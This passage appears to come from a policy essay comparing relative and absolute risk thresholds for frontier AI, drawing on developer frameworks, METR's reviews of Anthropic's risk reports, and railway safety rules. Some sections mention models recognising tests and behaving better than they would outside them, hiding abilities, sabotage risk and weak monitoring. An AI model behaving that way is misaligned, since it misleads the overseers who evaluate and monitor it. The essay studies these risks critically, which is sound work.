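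But the arithmetic depends on the two models being interchangeable. If OpenAI's model could do things that the competitor's could not, attackers would have a reason to use both. The developer also estimates its own marginal risk and earns money if the estimate is low. Once one company drops its safeguards, every company with such a clause has grounds to relax its own. OpenAI's last condition would keep its safeguards stronger than those of the least careful developer, but would let them fall most of the way to that level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

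Both sides could agree that Anthropic or OpenAI is more careful than its competitors and still disagree about whether it is careful enough. Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic, says a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### Ten small steps

Marginal tests have a further problem when they are repeated, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a model carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of serious harm, and the rule allows each new model 10 per cent more risk than the last. The first successor may carry 1.1 per cent and the second 1.21 per cent. The tenth may carry

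1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

No single step looks alarming, and every model passes its test. An absolute limit of 1.5 per cent would have stopped the fifth successor, which reaches 1.61 per cent. So would a relative test that compared each model with the original and allowed at most 50 per cent more risk. The drift therefore comes from moving the baseline, and a relative test with a fixed baseline avoids it.

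The same could happen under the European code if "similarly safe" allowed a small decline in safety and developers could use each new model as the reference for the next. Developers could prevent this by comparing every model with the one that had the full assessment.

OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons use both a moving baseline and a fixed one. A model belongs in the lowest tier if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or only minor help to experts. This baseline rises as public information improves, and search engines now include AI, so a model that would have been far ahead of a search engine in 2021 might have little advantage over one today. A model belongs in the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came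 out after 2021, so OpenAI's earlier chatbots and its competitors' can't raise this baseline.

If the baseline is fixed at the tools of 2021, a developer has to maintain expensive safeguards on a model that gives novices far more help than those tools did, even if it adds little to what they could get from other models in 2026. Determined attackers can avoid the safeguards by using those other models. But if that excused developers from maintaining safeguards, none would have to protect its model once one unprotected model was available.

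Capability thresholds also do not specify how well safeguards have to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2 of the framework, welcomes the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards include almost nothing about how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A developer could agree that a model is dangerous, add a weak filter and argue that it had met the requirement.

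### Better aligned and more dangerous

Developers often compare a new model's alignment with that of their earlier models. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report accompanying the new model, that it was the best-aligned model the company had released but probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger because they hire the experienced guide for harder climbs.

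The two statements are compatible because risk depends on more than how often a model misbehaves. It also depends on how much people let the model do and how much damage it can cause. Invented figures show how these combine:

| | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per 10,000 unsupervised tasks | 4 | 1 |
| Unsupervised tasks per year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Average damage per harmful action | $1,000 | $5,000 |
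| Expected damage per year | $400,000 | $5 million |

The new model misbehaves a quarter as often, but its expected damage is 12.5 times as high. To keep expected damage at its old level, it could misbehave at most once in 125,000 tasks.

"Better aligned than before" is also a claim about measured behaviour. If the new model is better at recognising tests, it may behave better in them than outside them, and part of the apparent improvement would then not be real. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

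The risk reports themselves make absolute claims. In the August report, Anthropic argues that the risk from misaligned models is low and supports this with several narrower claims. For example, it argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that harm from the misbehaviour it knows about should be low. It also says a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

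Part of the support for that last claim is relative, because Anthropic reasons from its experience with earlier models, none of which seemed to have such a problem. This is reasonable evidence as long as the new models resemble the old ones, but the report acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The report also relies on an assessment of the new models' behaviour and an examination of how Anthropic trained them.

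### METR's reviews of "low risk"

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these absolute claims. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. But in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated AI research.

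By August, Anthropic had changed its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* came out on 20 October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

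So a model can pass an absolute test of risk without being well aligned, because a badly aligned model is low-risk if it is too weak to do much harm. If the next model is just as well aligned but much more capable, METR loses its main reason for calling the risk low.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose someone who has not yet read such a report thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the developer's methods give a verdict of "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but also 70 per cent of the time when it is high. A "low" verdict should then reduce that person's estimate only to about 7.6 per cent. The verdict is probably correct, but mostly because the risk was probably low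 to begin with.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

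METR had much more access for the section on automated AI research, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. Crossing it still matters because the warning is meant to give the developer time to prepare.

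### Two rules from the railways

Railway engineers have long had a named relative rule and a named absolute rule for deciding how much risk to accept. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes both as options.

The French rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. "Globally" means that engineers add up the risks, so a new metro may cause more injuries at its doors if it prevents enough collisions. The rule is relative, but each new system has to match or improve on the last, so the baseline can only become safer, whereas the baseline under the 10 per cent rule for AI models became less safe.

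The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the lowest death rate of any age group. In developed countries this is the rate among children aged about 5 to 15, which the standard puts at roughly 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new transport system must not noticeably raise that rate. In practice, engineers allow it to add about a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. This limit is absolute because it doesn't depend on how dangerous existing railways are.

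The French rule needs a comparable system with a known safety record. A new metro does much the same job as the old one, so ten years without a serious accident on one line is good evidence about the next. But a new AI model often takes on work that no earlier model did. A few months without a serious incident from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about an agent that runs a company's computers. Severe failures may also be too rare to show up in such a short record.

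The German rule doesn't need a predecessor for comparison, but it requires an estimate of the new system's risk in deaths per person per year, which nobody can yet make reliably for a frontier AI model. The limit would also be too loose for large-scale disasters if developers applied it only to the risk to each individual. In a country of 300 million people, 1 death per 100,000 people per year is 3,000 deaths a year, the same number as in 60 incidents that each just reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.
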